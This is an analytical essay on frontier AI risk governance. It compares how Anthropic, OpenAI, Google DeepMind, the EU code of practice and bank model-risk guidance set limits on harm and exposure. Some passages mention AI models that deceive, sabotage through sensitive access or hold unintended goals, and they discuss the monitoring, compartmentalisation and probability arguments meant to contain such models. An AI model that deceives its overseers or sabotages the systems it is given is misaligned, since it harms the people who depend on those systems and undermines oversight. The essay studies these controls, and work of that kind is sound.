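The retailer can compare the cost of approval with the refunds it saves because both are in dollars. It has no accepted way to compare either with a customer's privacy, and a hospital would have the same difficulty with a patient's life. Nagaraj and Lee avoid converting everything into money by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm. Their method then finds every combination of controls that meets all the limits, instead of producing a single number for total risk.

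This makes the conflict easier to see, but someone still has to choose the limits, and each choice implies a price. Suppose a filter costs $500 a day and reduces the expected number of files disclosed each day from ten to five. If the retailer doesn't buy the filter, it is valuing customers' privacy at less than $100 per file. The customers, who haven't been asked, might disagree.

Frontier AI companies mostly make these decisions themselves. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness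 Framework* (2025), the company's leadership decides.

Outsiders have some influence. Anthropic must seek an external review if a risk report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but the policy does not let them stop a release. People who might suffer the harm have no formal role in the decision.

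Competition makes it harder to keep limits strict. A rival retailer that doesn't use the $500 filter saves 5 cents per session, and its customers probably can't tell that their files are less safe.

Anthropic changed its policy for a related reason. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

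The argument is reasonable for a single company, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, the limits loosen everywhere. Anthropic has kept a stricter commitment for one situation. If it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can also pause in other situations, as it did with general releases in November.

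Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks competition can also improve safety. He says when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies became more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and it concerns practices that recruits can see, whereas many exposure limits are invisible from outside.

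Amodei also proposes legislation that would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It would limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of frontier development. Rules that applied to every company would remove much of the advantage of loosening limits. Bank regulators have similarly set the Basel limit on loans to one borrower for years, rather than leaving it to the lending bank.

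### What current frameworks and rules rely on

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The three best-known start from capability rather than from the probability of harm or the amount at stake. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, the company identifies the capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. EU and banking rules give the other two factors more weight:

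| Framework | When stronger measures apply | Main basis | Role of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | At capability or usage thresholds | Capability, then probability | Access to sensitive assets is part of one threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 | At the High and Critical capability levels | Capability | Mostly enters through security measures |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | At critical capability levels | Capability | Mostly enters through security measures |
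| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | When a risk is not acceptable under the company's criteria | Capability and probability | Staged access is one possible safeguard |
| US bank guidance on model risk, 2011 | When a model is uncertain, widely used or could have a large impact | Probability and exposure | Helps determine how much checking a model needs |

A capability threshold lets a company act without estimating how often harm will occur. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without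 a person guiding each step.

However, how much a company could lose depends on a model's access as well as its capability. Astra has the same abilities in a sealed test environment as it has with an administrator's password, but it can reach far more with the password. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident reflects this, since it includes stricter isolation as well as monitoring. OpenAI is also revising its framework to cover training as well as deployment.

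Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, calls the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and limited external accountability.

Anthropic comes closest to including exposure in a threshold. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. Giving the same model more access could therefore push it past the threshold. Anthropic recommends measures at this point including compartmentalisation and restrictions that reduce a model's opportunities for sabotage.

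Once a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic relies mainly on an argument from probability. Two of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) are that expected harm from known misalignment (a model having goals its developer did not intend) is low and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

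These words allow very different conclusions. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail is 0.4 percent. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent, the chance is 2 percent. The argument also includes a claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Model misspecification could enter here, because a missing route to harm would undermine the other estimates.

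The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They also agree to set criteria for accepting a risk, usually with tiers that depend at least partly on capability, and to leave a safety margin. The code does not set a maximum loss. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices meet the code and California's law on frontier AI.

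The 2011 US bank guidance was written for models that produce estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. It treated a model as riskier if it was complex, its inputs were uncertain, the bank used it widely or its errors could have a large impact. Banks could respond by improving the model or limiting its use. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this process to agents, using containment instead of capital.

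The type of argument can also change as a model moves from research to public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) emphasises sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once the public has access. A developer can limit exposure most directly in its own test environment. Once outsiders can act on a model's answers, the developer has to rely more on evidence that serious harm is unlikely.
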